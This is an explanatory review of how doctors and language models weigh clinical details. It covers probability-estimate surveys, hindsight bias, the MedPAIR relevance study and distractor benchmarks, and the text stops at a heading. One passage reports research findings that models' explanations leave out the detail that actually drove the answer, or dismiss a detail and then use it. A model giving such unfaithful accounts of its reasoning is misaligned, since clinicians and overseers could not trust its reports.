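*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors, estimated how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul that used an adapted version of the questions. The table gives the median estimates and, in brackets, the values the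 researchers took from published evidence.

| Disease and place | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, US | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Pneumonia, Istanbul | 20% (5%) | 85% (6.2%) | 10% (4.1%) |
| Breast cancer, US | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Breast cancer, Istanbul | 10% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (2.5–8.7%) | 10% (0%) |
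| Poor blood supply to the heart, US | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |

Every median is too high, some by a factor of ten or more. Both groups also answered a question that required no medical knowledge. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease? Among 1,000 people, the one with the disease and about 50 without it would test positive, so the answer is about 2%. The median answer in both surveys was 95%.

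Morgan and colleagues separated the starting estimate from the weight given to the test by dividing each practitioner's odds after the result by their odds before it, which gives the likelihood ratio the practitioner had in effect used. For a positive chest X-ray, the median was 4.8, compared with a measured ratio of 2.6. Practitioners therefore tended to give the result too much weight, but their starting estimates caused more of the error. A practitioner who started from a more realistic one in three and used the inflated ratio would reach 71%, whereas one who started from 80% and used the correct ratio would reach 91%.

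The starting estimate for pneumonia depended on how the practitioners judged the patient's details. The patient was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough, worsening breathlessness and faint breath sounds low in the right lung. The practitioners appear to have given these details too much weight, or forgotten how often people with such symptoms have something else. The woman in the breast cancer question had no symptoms or special risk factors, so there they greatly overestimated how common the disease is.

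Practitioners weighed some test results more accurately than others. For urine cultures, their median likelihood ratios matched the measured ones. For a positive exercise test of the heart, they in effect used a ratio of 21, when the measured ratio is between 2.0 and 2.7. For a negative mammogram, their median ratio was 1.0, so the typical practitioner did not lower the estimated chance of breast cancer.

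The practitioners also disagreed widely with one another. One question described a man whose urine smelled bad but who had no pain or difficulty urinating. The middle half of their estimates of the chance that he had a urinary infection, given a positive culture, ranged from 30% to 95%. Based on the evidence, the chance was at most 8.3%. About half of the practitioners were still in specialist training, but the fully trained doctors did about as badly.

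The evidence values also have problems. For COVID-19, Ataç and colleagues put the probability at up to 56% before the test and 0.04% after a negative one. To lower the probability that much, a test would have to catch at least 99.97% of infections, and no swab test does. The family physicians' median estimate of 50% after a negative test was probably too high, but by less than the comparison with 0.04% suggests. The two surveys also use different values for chest X-rays. In the Istanbul figures, a positive X-ray raises the probability of pneumonia from 5% to 6.2%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, half the American value.

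A wrong probability doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of the American practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics for the smoker. If her true chance of pneumonia was 15%, prescribing them was the right choice as long as antibiotics help a patient with pneumonia at least about six times as much as they harm a patient without it. Morgan and colleagues suspect that many practitioners don't think in probabilities at all, in which case the survey partly measured an unfamiliar skill.

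Doctors with real patients seem to adjust the weight they give a test result to the situation. In *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* (Houben, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2010), 87 Dutch primary care doctors recorded how likely they thought disease was when they ordered blood and other laboratory tests, and later how they read the results. For 742 patients, at least one value fell outside the laboratory's normal range. Doctors read such results as normal 67% of the time when they had thought the patient probably had no disease, but only 20% of the time when they had felt sure of disease.

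This is roughly consistent with Bayes' theorem, although it may look like doctors seeing what they expect. Normal ranges usually exclude about 5% of healthy people, so a healthy person who has ten unrelated tests has about a 40% chance of at least one "abnormal" result. Patients in the Dutch study averaged 9.9 tests each. A slightly high value therefore means little in someone who is probably well. However, the patients whom doctors thought healthy may also have had milder abnormalities, and Houben and colleagues did not check who turned out to be ill.

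### Different findings, same diagnosis

Two doctors can pick different details as decisive without either being wrong. *Correlates of Diagnostic Accuracy in Patients with Nonspecific Complaints* (Hertwig, Meier and colleagues, 2013) cites research on sore throats caused by streptococcus bacteria. Some doctors relied almost entirely on fever and an inflamed throat, while others ignored both and looked for swollen tonsils and the absence of a cough. Findings that come from the same disease tend to occur together, so one can often stand in for another. For example, one doctor could name full neck veins as decisive and another swollen legs, and both would be using the same evidence.

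Hertwig and colleagues gave 112 Swiss doctors six real emergency histories with vague complaints such as weakness or tiredness. For each history, the doctors wrote down their leading diagnosis and the details they considered crucial to it. Two experienced specialists had already determined the correct diagnosis for each history, using 30 days of follow-up, and picked one or two key clues. On average, 34% of the doctors put the correct diagnosis first.

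The doctors agreed little about which details were crucial in the six vague histories. Hertwig and colleagues define cue consensus as the share of doctors who call a given detail crucial. It averaged 28% in these histories, counting only details chosen by at least 5% of the doctors. In a seventh history, of a man with typical heart attack pain, 73% called the pain on the left side of his chest crucial, and 99% got the diagnosis right.

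Doctors used different details from the history of an 88-year-old woman to correctly diagnose her urinary infection. Specialists considered fever and restlessness the key clues, but 36% of the doctors who named neither still made the correct diagnosis. Loss of appetite wasn't on the specialists' list, yet 18 of the 22 doctors who called it crucial diagnosed her correctly. If relevance labels were based on the specialists' list, those 18 doctors' choice of loss of appetite would be marked wrong despite their correct diagnosis.

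In other histories, no other detail could substitute for the key one. One described a 78-year-old woman with heart failure who had been losing weight, eating little, sleeping a lot and getting breathless on exertion. Only 17 of the 112 doctors called the breathlessness crucial, and 13 of them diagnosed heart failure, compared with 3 of the other 95.

A majority vote can also pick the wrong detail. In the history of an 84-year-old woman, the correct diagnosis was frailty, a general loss of strength and resilience. The most popular clue, chosen by 59 doctors, was her rapid decline over the previous two weeks. Only 4 of them diagnosed frailty, because the sudden change made many suspect a stroke or similar disease. Of the 25 who chose her slow decline over 30 years, 17 diagnosed frailty. Histories with more agreement tended to have more correct diagnoses (a correlation of 0.74), but with only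 six histories this could be chance (p = 0.09).

Ignoring other details also seemed to help. Doctors who named all of the specialists' clues and nothing else were right 93% of the time on average, compared with 65% for those who named the same clues along with others. But the doctors wrote down their clues together with a diagnosis, so they may have chosen some clues to justify a diagnosis they had already made. For example, a doctor who had decided on pneumonia would naturally list the cough and leave out the hiccups.

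More experienced doctors did slightly worse in this study, with a correlation of −0.25 between years of experience and accuracy. This is partly because the family doctors were on average 18 years older than the hospital doctors and less used to such cases. When 20 of the doctors diagnosed the same histories again about four weeks later, their first and second scores had a correlation of 0.61, so skill on these cases was fairly stable.

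Hertwig and colleagues would have preferred to compare the doctors' choices with measured sensitivities and specificities, but few exist for vague symptoms. This shortage is a reason to use expert judgement. Heart failure in breathless emergency patients is one of the better-studied problems in diagnosis, but for a symptom such as "feels subdued", a doctor's opinion may be the only available estimate.

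### Relevance in hindsight

The two Swiss specialists knew each patient's final diagnosis when they chose the key clues. Anyone who labels an old hospital record after reading it to the end also knows the diagnosis, and this knowledge changes which details look important.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of historical events and psychotherapy cases, each with four possible outcomes. He told some students nothing about the outcome and told the others that one of the four had happened, which was false for most of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been and rated the relevance of every fact from 1 to 7.

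Reading that an outcome had happened raised students' estimates of its probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and also changed how relevant they rated the facts. One passage about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won gave this fact an average relevance of 5.8, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkas had won and 4.3 among those who weren't told the outcome. Some other facts were rated highly relevant whatever outcome the students believed.

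Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. They still overestimated what they would have known. So telling a doctor to ignore the final diagnosis while labelling a record may not work.

Doctors are also susceptible to hindsight bias. The psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 75 physicians the case of a 37-year-old bartender with painful, swollen joints. Physicians who were told at the start that he had one of two unlikely diseases rated that diagnosis two to three times as likely as physicians who were not told a diagnosis. The effect did not appear for the two more plausible diseases. Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) looked for the same bias among 160 physicians and trainees at hospital case conferences. Half estimated the probabilities of the possible diagnoses before hearing the correct one, and half afterwards. The less experienced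 participants showed the bias in both easy and hard cases, while the more experienced showed it only in easy ones.

If the breathless woman turns out to have a blood clot in her lung, a reader who knows this may decide that the absence of fever and of a third heart sound obviously made pneumonia and heart failure unlikely. But before the diagnosis, the absent heart sound had lowered the probability of heart failure by only three percentage points.

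### Checking decisions against outcomes

Researchers can still use outcomes to judge whether doctors gave the right weight to what they knew, if they consider only information available at the time. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, did this for heart attacks, using 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. They trained a program on some of the visits to predict which patients would benefit from a test for blocked heart arteries, then compared its predictions for the remaining visits with doctors' decisions and patients' later health.

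Doctors tested many patients who had little to gain. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests led to treatment for a blockage, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. At a cost limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, 62% of all tests were not worth doing. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. In the highest-risk group of untested patients, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk is above 2%.

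The doctors might have had good reasons for not testing those patients, such as their being too frail for treatment. But some of the high-risk patients hadn't even had an electrocardiogram, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble, and 4.3% of the patients without one also had a serious event. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found further evidence by comparing hospital shifts with different testing rates. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year.

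Doctors erred partly because they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. Chest pain does make a heart attack more likely, but not by as much as doctors assumed. They gave too little weight to earlier laboratory results and vital signs such as blood pressure, which are harder to take in at a glance.

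Doctors also seemed to use too few details. A simple statistical model predicted their testing decisions best with 49 variables, but predicted the test results best with 224. Doctors mostly gave those 49 reasonable weights. Their larger mistake was to leave out many weak clues that together were quite informative about risk. Unlike in the Swiss study, experience appeared to help. Doctors with more years in practice ordered fewer tests overall and matched them better to patients' risk.

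Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not assume that the program was right whenever it disagreed with a doctor, and they found that doctors had been making good use of information that it lacked. The program's data included only one symptom per visit, the one that the triage nurse thought most important, and nothing about how the patient looked or what the electrocardiogram showed. If its predictions had been correct, testing all the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested would have found about ten times as many blockages as the doctors' own tests did, which is implausible. Adding electrocardiograms for the patients who had them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients, including all the highest-risk untested patients.

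A model trained to imitate these doctors would learn to give too much weight to chest pain and too little to old blood results. But a model trained only on what the hospital recorded could overestimate the risk to patients whom a doctor sensibly decided not to test after seeing and listening to them.

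## Comparing the sentences that doctors and models rely on

A model can reach the same diagnosis as a doctor while relying on different details, so comparing their answers doesn't show whether they weigh a case in the same way. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees to answer medical exam questions and mark how much each sentence of the case mattered. The researchers compared these ratings with estimates of which sentences four language models relied on, and tested whether the models did better when given only the sentences that the trainees considered important.

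The models and trainees often picked different sentences. The paper reports that models improve greatly with the trainees' selection, but much of that improvement may come from the comparison using different sets of questions.

### How the trainees labelled the cases

The questions came from four collections.

| Source | Type of question | Options | Sampled | Final set | Trainees' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
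| MMLU | General medical exam questions | 4 | 250 | 193 | 84% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | Real cases that were hard to diagnose | 4 | 750 | 582 | 55% |
| MedBullets | Practice questions for the US licensing exam | 4 | 250 | 207 | 66% |
| MedXpertQA | Very hard specialist questions | 10 | 750 | 318 | 24% |

Nearly all the trainees were medical students, most of them in their third or fourth year. At least three trainees answered each question and then gave every sentence one of three relevance labels. "High" meant the question could not be answered without the sentence, "low" that the sentence gave context or minor clues, and "irrelevant" that it had no bearing on the answer. Trainees took 3.3 minutes per question on average. The cases in the final set average 21 sentences, which leaves about nine seconds per sentence, including the time to read the case and answer the question.

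The researchers discarded the labels of anyone who answered the question incorrectly, which left 2,918 of 6,224 sets. This eliminated about 600 of the 2,000 questions, which nobody had answered correctly. The researchers also removed 104 questions in which every sentence was highly relevant, leaving 1,300.

The remaining questions have about two sets of labels each, and some have only one. To combine them, the researchers scored "high" as 1, "low" as 0.5 and "irrelevant" as 0, and counted a sentence as highly relevant if its average was above 0.66. The paper calls this majority voting, but a sentence that one trainee rated "high" and two rated "low" would average 0.67 and count as highly relevant.

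Some labels probably come from lucky guesses. If three people guess at random on a question with ten options, there is a 27% chance that at least one is right, and with four options the chance is 58%. The trainees could skip questions they didn't know, and skipped about a fifth, so they guessed less often than if they had been required to answer every question. But a correct answer doesn't prove that a trainee knew which sentences led to it.

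### Measuring which sentences a model used

For three of the models, Llama-70B, Qwen-72B and Qwen-14B, the researchers estimated how much each input sentence contributed to the model's answer. They used a context attribution method introduced in *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024).

ContextCite first records the model's answer to the full text. It then deletes a random selection of sentences, with each sentence having a 50% chance of staying, and measures how probable the model now finds its original answer. After repeating this with different random selections, usually 32 times, it looks for the set of scores that best predicts the results:

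log-odds of the original answer ≈ constant + sum of the scores of the sentences left in

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. It suits this sum because, unlike a probability, it has no upper or lower limit. ContextCite also pushes the scores of sentences with little effect to zero, so 32 trials can be enough even for a text of 98 sentences. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

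Suppose a model reads four sentences about the breathless 68-year-old woman and gives a 90% probability of heart failure, which is a log-odds of 2.2. The invented scores below, plus a constant of −0.3, add up to 2.2.

| Sentence | Score | Probability of "heart failure" without it |
|---|---|---|
| She has had heart failure before | 2.0 | 55% |
| She has no fever | 0.5 | 85% |
| She is allergic to penicillin | 0 | 90% |
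| She is a retired teacher | 0 | 90% |

The scores show which sentences caused the model's answer, whether or not they were good reasons for it. If the model misread "no fever" as a fever and answered "pneumonia", that sentence would get a high score for "pneumonia", even though the absence of fever is evidence against that diagnosis.

Repeated information is harder to score. Suppose two sentences mention her earlier heart failure and either one is enough for the model. A test that deleted only one sentence at a time would score both at zero, because the answer would never change. ContextCite sometimes deletes both, so it would give each a score of about 1.0. These scores are more sensible, but they wrongly predict that deleting one sentence would weaken the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding up scores may fail when several sentences contain the same information, as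 they often do in medical records.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In "She takes a diuretic. She stopped it last week", the second sentence makes little sense without the first. A sentence may also get a low score if it states something the model already learned in training. This could matter for published exam questions, which may be in the model's training data.

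ContextCite doesn't measure the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much information passes from one word to another, although Hao and colleagues describe its scores as an approximation of attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested attention as an alternative to ContextCite and found that it did almost as well with one model but poorly with another.

### Asking a model what it used

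The researchers gave the fourth model, GPT-4o, the trainees' instructions instead of using ContextCite. They did this three times and took the majority label for each sentence. The sentences GPT-4o labels as relevant may not be the ones that determine its answer.

A model's explanation can leave out the detail that most influenced its answer. In an exam question analyzed in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other detail, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned the vital signs and the patient's refusal of further treatment, which had much smaller effects.

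Models can also call a detail irrelevant and then use it. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Llama model that dismissed a remark about a parrot's feathers as a red herring, but then treated it as a clue and chose the wrong blood cell. When the researchers blocked the model from using the remark, it answered correctly.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six models on 150 exam questions by removing the clinical details that the models cited in their explanations. Only 23.3% of those details were necessary for the answer. But a detail can contribute to an answer without being necessary. If the woman has earlier heart failure, full neck veins and a third heart sound, a model could use all three and still answer "heart failure" after losing any one of them. Several findings often support a correct diagnosis, which may also help explain why correct answers often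 seemed to depend less on the cited details than incorrect ones did.

Measured reliance is therefore better evidence of what drives a model's answer than an explanation is, although neither shows what *should* drive it. Hong and colleagues found that the most influential sentence in an ordinary exam question was often a key clinical finding. Always blocking that sentence lowered the accuracy of three models by 8 to 10 percentage points.

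### How often the models agreed with the trainees

To compare ContextCite's scores with the trainees' labels, Hao and colleagues counted the sentences the trainees had marked as highly relevant in each case and took the same number of top-scoring sentences from the model. GPT-4o could label any number of sentences "high", so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA | Overall agreement |
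|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 70.7% | 62.1% | 66.6% | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen-14B | 56.9% | 59.1% | 53.9% | 51.9% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o (self-reported) | 50.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 52.1% | 47.7% |
| Qwen-72B | 26.9% | 45.5% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 44.9% |

Even the closest match, Llama-70B, missed about a third of the sentences that the trainees considered essential. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often a random choice would match, which the paper doesn't report. If the trainees marked 10 of 21 sentences as highly relevant, choosing 10 at random would match 48% of theirs on average. Some of the models may therefore have done no better than chance.

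The paper also doesn't report how often the trainees agreed with one another. In the Swiss study of vague emergency complaints, doctors agreed little about which details were crucial. If two trainees agreed on about two thirds of the sentences, Llama-70B's 65.9% would be as good as anyone could expect.

Higher accuracy did not necessarily mean closer agreement with the trainees. On the MMLU questions, Qwen-72B answered 89% correctly but had only 27% agreement, while Llama-70B answered 78% correctly and had 71% agreement. Qwen-72B may have reached the right answers in other ways, as doctors can. It may also have known many answers so well that deleting sentences barely affected it, in which case the scores based on those deletions would mostly be noise.

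The opening sentences, which usually give the patient's age, sex and main complaint, tended to rank highest for all four models and for the trainees. After the opening, ContextCite's average scores were nearly flat, while the trainees' labels varied more across the case.

The paper's one worked example casts some doubt on the matching. The case opens by saying that a 29-year-old woman has had low back pain for five days. The trainees marked only that sentence as highly relevant, so Llama-70B should also have had one "high" label, but the example gives it three. The trainees gave a "low" label to her new job, which involves walking several miles a day, and to the statement that the pain does not spread and did not follow an injury.

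The example also shows how little can remain after filtering. A model that saw only the opening sentence would have to choose among ten disorders of the sacrum (the bone at the base of the spine), knowing only the patient's age and sex and that her back had hurt for five days. The correct answer is "right-on-right sacral torsion", which nobody could work out from that sentence.

### What happened when the researchers removed sentences

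The researchers next deleted every sentence that the trainees had labelled "low" or "irrelevant" and had the models answer again. They also gave GPT-4o cases that contained only the sentences that Qwen-72B, Llama-70B or GPT-4o itself favoured. The table shows GPT-4o's original accuracy and the change in percentage points.

| Who chose the sentences to keep | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
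|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (full case) | 95.6% | 68.5% | 74.5% | 16.4% |
| Trainees | +0.8 | +10.2 | +9.6 | +24.8 |
| GPT-4o | +1.8 | +10.4 | +8.6 | +8.8 |
| Qwen-72B | −1.8 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +24.6 |
| Llama-70B | −2.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +22.4 |

Removing text can help a model that has found the right information but is distracted by the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B answered general-knowledge questions better when they gave it only the sentences it had relied on in its first attempt. They selected those sentences without human labels.

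However, the accuracies before and after the trainees' filtering appear to come from different sets of questions. GPT-4o's original 95.6% on MMLU matches 260 correct answers out of 272, the size of the full collection before sampling. No whole number of correct answers out of the 193 final questions gives 95.6%. The original JAMA and MedBullets accuracies also fit the full collections but not the final questions. All four accuracies after filtering fit the final 1,300 questions.

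This matters most for MedXpertQA, where the final set has only 318 of the full collection's 2,450 questions. Each of the 318 was answered correctly by at least one trainee, so they were probably easier than the rest. If so, some of the 24.8-point gain would have appeared even if the researchers hadn't deleted any sentences.

The same problem exaggerates the overall result. The paper reports that GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 39.3% to 73.0%, a gain of almost 34 points. The very hard MedXpertQA questions make up about 60% of the weight in the first figure and 24% in the second. If both figures used the final set's mix of sources, accuracy would rise from 60.7% to 73.0%, a gain of about 12 points. This adjustment still doesn't correct for the easier questions within each source.

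The trainees' improvement may come entirely from this selection. Their accuracy was 48.3% on the 2,000 full cases and 67.2% on 248 filtered ones. If each question got about the same number of answers, dropping the questions that nobody got right would by itself raise the trainees' accuracy to about 67%.

The filters can still be compared with one another if the researchers tested them all on the same questions. GPT-4o's own choice of sentences did about as well as the trainees' on three of the four sources, but helped much less on the fourth, MedXpertQA. The paper calls GPT-4o's labels the least reliable and says they sometimes lowered its accuracy, but the table shows no drop in accuracy.

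A filter's agreement with the trainees did not predict how much it would help, either. Qwen-72B's filter agreed with them least, but it gave better results on every source than Llama-70B's, which agreed with them most.

Hao and colleagues did not test removing sentences at random, which would have shown how much models gain from reading less text. The filters based on Qwen-72B and Llama-70B are a partial substitute because they should keep as many sentences as the trainees did. On the JAMA questions, GPT-4o scored 6 to 10 points higher with the trainees' selection than with the filters' selections, so the trainees' choice of sentences probably helped beyond shortening the text.

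Showing the model only the sentences labelled essential may have helped it by pointing to the answer. Every label came from someone who had already chosen the correct answer, which is similar to labelling a record in hindsight. Suppose a question asks why the 68-year-old woman is breathless, and the answer is heart failure. Trainees who know this will keep her earlier heart failure and swollen legs, and may drop her cough and the crackles in her lungs. A model that sees only what they kept has an easier problem than the doctor who met her.

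The *MedPAIR* project website now presents a revised analysis that should correct the mismatch between question sets. It scores every condition out of the same 933 questions, drawn from all four sources. It also compares each model's answers to the same questions before and after filtering, using a stricter significance threshold because there are many comparisons. But its charts highlight the gain from the best of several filters, which will tend to look larger than the gain from a filter chosen in advance. The analysis still describes no condition in which sentences are removed at random.

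### The spurious rate

Filtering also made some correct answers wrong. Hao and colleagues measure this with a "spurious rate", which is meant to show how often a model depends on information that the trainees thought unimportant:

spurious rate = questions right with the full case but wrong after removal ÷ questions right with the full case

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the full cases. After the removal, 8 of those 80 answers become wrong, so the spurious rate is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%. If 12 of the 20 wrong answers also become right, the model's accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. Accuracy alone would not show that a tenth of the originally correct answers needed the deleted text. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which removes one reasoning step at a time, defines separate "damage" and "rescue" rates for the two kinds of change.

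| Model | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 6.5% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Qwen-72B | 2.6% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama-70B | 1.6% | 8.9% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 9.8% | 13.9% | 18.5% | 8.8% |

These published rates appear too low because the researchers divided by all the questions instead of only those the model had answered correctly. On MMLU, for instance, the four rates correspond to 4, 5, 3 and 19 questions out of 193.

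The difference is largest where models get few questions right. GPT-4o's 4.1% on MedXpertQA is 13 of 318 questions. It answered 131 correctly after the removal, so it answered at most 144 correctly before. By the paper's formula, its spurious rate is at least 13 ÷ 144, or 9%. The same calculation for Qwen-14B gives at least 29%, compared with the published 8.8%.

Even a correctly calculated rate would be hard to interpret. A model that is guessing between ten options may change its answer after any edit, so some of these changes are probably just instability. Removing sentences at random would have shown how many such changes to expect.

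The name also assumes that the trainees were right to discard the deleted sentences. Suppose the woman has pneumonia and a normal BNP, which is strong evidence against heart failure. If the trainees marked that result as unimportant and a model changed its answer to heart failure without it, the change would count as evidence of spurious reasoning, even though the model had been using one of the best negative findings in the case.

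### What the trainees marked as unimportant

A board-certified physician on the team reviewed the labels. The highly relevant text contained more anatomical terms and more descriptions of change, such as "progressive" and "increased". The less relevant text contained more negative findings and more details about medicines, allergies, travel, smoking and drug use. Its typical words included "unremarkable", "noncontributory", "metformin" (a diabetes drug) and "albuterol" (an asthma drug).

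The physician also compared the original and shortened versions of 30 randomly chosen questions. The deleted sentences included redundant clinical details, negative results not essential to the main complaint, unimportant timing details, and background history with little clinical information. The paper doesn't report how many sentences of each kind were deleted or how many were deleted by mistake.

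It would be wrong to conclude that the trainees independently judged negative findings to be unimportant, because the instructions had largely decided that for them. They had to give a "low" to:

- a negative history that contradicts or does not support the diagnosis
- in a question about diagnosis, a sentence that could rule out the diagnosis under consideration
- in a question about treatment, a sentence that rules out other conditions needing different treatment
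- in a question about treatment, the result of an earlier treatment, particularly one that failed

These rules conflict with how doctors use such information. Ruling out heart failure can make pneumonia the best explanation, and an antibiotic's failure is a reason to choose another. The researchers deleted "low" sentences along with "irrelevant" ones, so the filtered cases lacked evidence like this.

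The questions also help explain why allergies and medicines ranked low. Each case came with only one question, often about the diagnosis, and the trainees did not label the same case again for a different decision, such as which antibiotic to prescribe. Hao and colleagues plan to use the dataset for fine-tuning, so a model could learn from it that allergies tend to be unimportant.

### From exam questions to patient records

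Other researchers have labelled sentences from real records, using different rules. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) matches questions that patients posted on public health forums with similar hospital discharge summaries. Annotators mark each sentence "essential", "supplementary" or "not relevant" to a clinician's version of the question. They must mark every sentence that contains critical information "essential", even if several contain the same information.

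In *MedPAIR*, by contrast, the deleted text included redundant details. Marking every supporting sentence makes sense for checking where an answer came from, but one is enough when the aim is to shorten a case. A model trained on both datasets would therefore get conflicting labels for a repeated finding unless the training data also specified what the labels were for.

Another approach grades facts by their importance to the patient's care as a whole. *ASCRIBE* (2026), which describes a system for writing clinical notes in Thai, uses six levels. One is for facts that clinical standards require even if they don't affect the diagnosis or treatment. Another is for facts that may be useful in later care. The woman's allergy would fit this level during a visit about her breathlessness.

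A language model's grades agreed fairly well with those of physicians, with a kappa of 0.743. Its average error was 0.604 levels, which doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that most mistakes were between neighbouring levels. If the kappa is the ordinary kind, the model gave the wrong level to at most 26% of the facts, so its mistakes must have averaged more than two levels each.

Of the 29 trainees who answered a survey afterwards, 45% thought the exam questions' multiple-choice format was moderately similar to clinical practice, and 38% thought it only slightly similar. Most described the labelling as moderately ambiguous. Hao and colleagues call the labels a "gold standard" in one place, but elsewhere describe them more cautiously as "consensus-based approximations rather than definitive ground truth".

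The study shows that in exam questions, models from 2024 often didn't rely on the same sentences as medical students who knew the answer, even when the models answered correctly. It also suggests that the students' selection helped GPT-4o more than equally short selections based on the other two models, at least on three of the four sources. It can't show how practising doctors judge relevance, because almost none of the participants were doctors yet.

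It also cannot show that removing "irrelevant" sentences from a patient's record would be safe. An exam writer has chosen which facts to include, made sure that one answer is correct, and asked a single question about the case, but a doctor with a real patient has to find out which facts are missing and make several decisions from the same record.

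## How irrelevant details change models' answers

Researchers can add a distractor, a detail that should not matter, and count how many of a model's answers change, as well as deleting sentences to see which ones it relied on. For the breathless 68-year-old woman, a researcher could add "Her neighbour's dog recently had pneumonia" and ask again for the most likely diagnosis. A model that switches from heart failure to pneumonia has used a sentence with no diagnostic value.

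The test works only if the added detail really is irrelevant, and in several studies it was something a doctor would want to know.

### Remarks that point to a wrong answer

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedDistractQA, a test that adds irrelevant sentences to the licensing exam questions in MedQA. GPT-4o wrote each sentence to include a medical term from one of the wrong answer options without adding anything about the patient's illness. In one version of the test, the term has a non-medical meaning, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". In the other, a person or animal other than the patient has the medical problem, as in "My aunt's fish had a heart attack".

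One question describes a drowsy 46-year-old man with slurred speech who smells of alcohol. The added sentence mentions that his aunt has a friend who carries sweets because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o chose low blood sugar as the cause of the man's symptoms and gave the friend's sweets as a reason.

All 29 models did worse with the distractors. The losses ranged from 1.3 to 17.9 percentage points.

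| Type of model | Number tested | Average loss, non-medical meaning | Average loss, bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Open, general | 18 | 10.9 points | 10.6 points |
| Open, medical | 3 | 10.0 points | 9.0 points |

Models that scored higher on the original questions lost less accuracy when irrelevant details were added, and the original scores accounted for about half of the variation in that loss between models. Irrelevant details are probably less likely to change a model's answer when it is confident in the right one.

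Medical fine-tuning made no significant difference overall, but three medical models are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Two of them, Meerkat and UltraMedical, started from the same Llama model. Meerkat lost significantly less accuracy than the original Llama, while UltraMedical lost slightly more, so the effect may depend on the training examples. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information did not help significantly either.

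Vishwanath and colleagues also tried adding the paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, that was most similar to the question. This should have been useful, but a similar paragraph can still describe the wrong disease. Most models did worse, with effects ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9.

### What the distractors measure

Every distractor in MedDistractQA points to a wrong answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure how models react to irrelevant details in general. Many distractors are also absurd, and a model that has learned from exam questions may treat a strange remark as a hint, because exam writers usually include a sentence for a reason. GPT-4o did this in another example, where a patient joked that a novel's plot was as twisted as "a single-stranded DNA". The model called the joke a "hint" and chose a virus with single-stranded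 DNA.

A later experiment supports this explanation. Hong and colleagues added similar remarks to questions that four open models answered correctly about 65% of the time. Accuracy fell to 40.8% when the remark pointed to a wrong option and rose to 78.5% when it pointed to the right one, so the models were using the remark as a clue in both cases.

Their test is deliberately harsh. For each question, a model wrote up to 24 candidate distractors of each type, and the researchers kept the one that pushed a reference model furthest towards a wrong answer. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points of accuracy, which is closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary stray remark. Meerkat lost about 25 points and the Llama model it came from about 24, so Meerkat no longer had the advantage it showed in the easier test. Telling three models to ignore irrelevant text changed their accuracy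 by at most half a point.

Hong and colleagues got much better results by blocking a sentence inside the model. Their method finds the sentence that most influences the answer, compares the model's internal representation of it with that of the rest of the case, and blocks it only if the two are unusually different. This raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points on the questions with distractors and lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 points on the same questions without them.

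The method could block an important fact that has little to do with the rest of the case. If a doctor asks which antibiotic to give the breathless woman, her penicillin allergy should strongly influence the answer, but the method might block it because it doesn't resemble the sentences about her heart and lungs. Hong and colleagues tested the method on exam questions, which rarely include several decisions about one patient.

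### Doctors are distracted too

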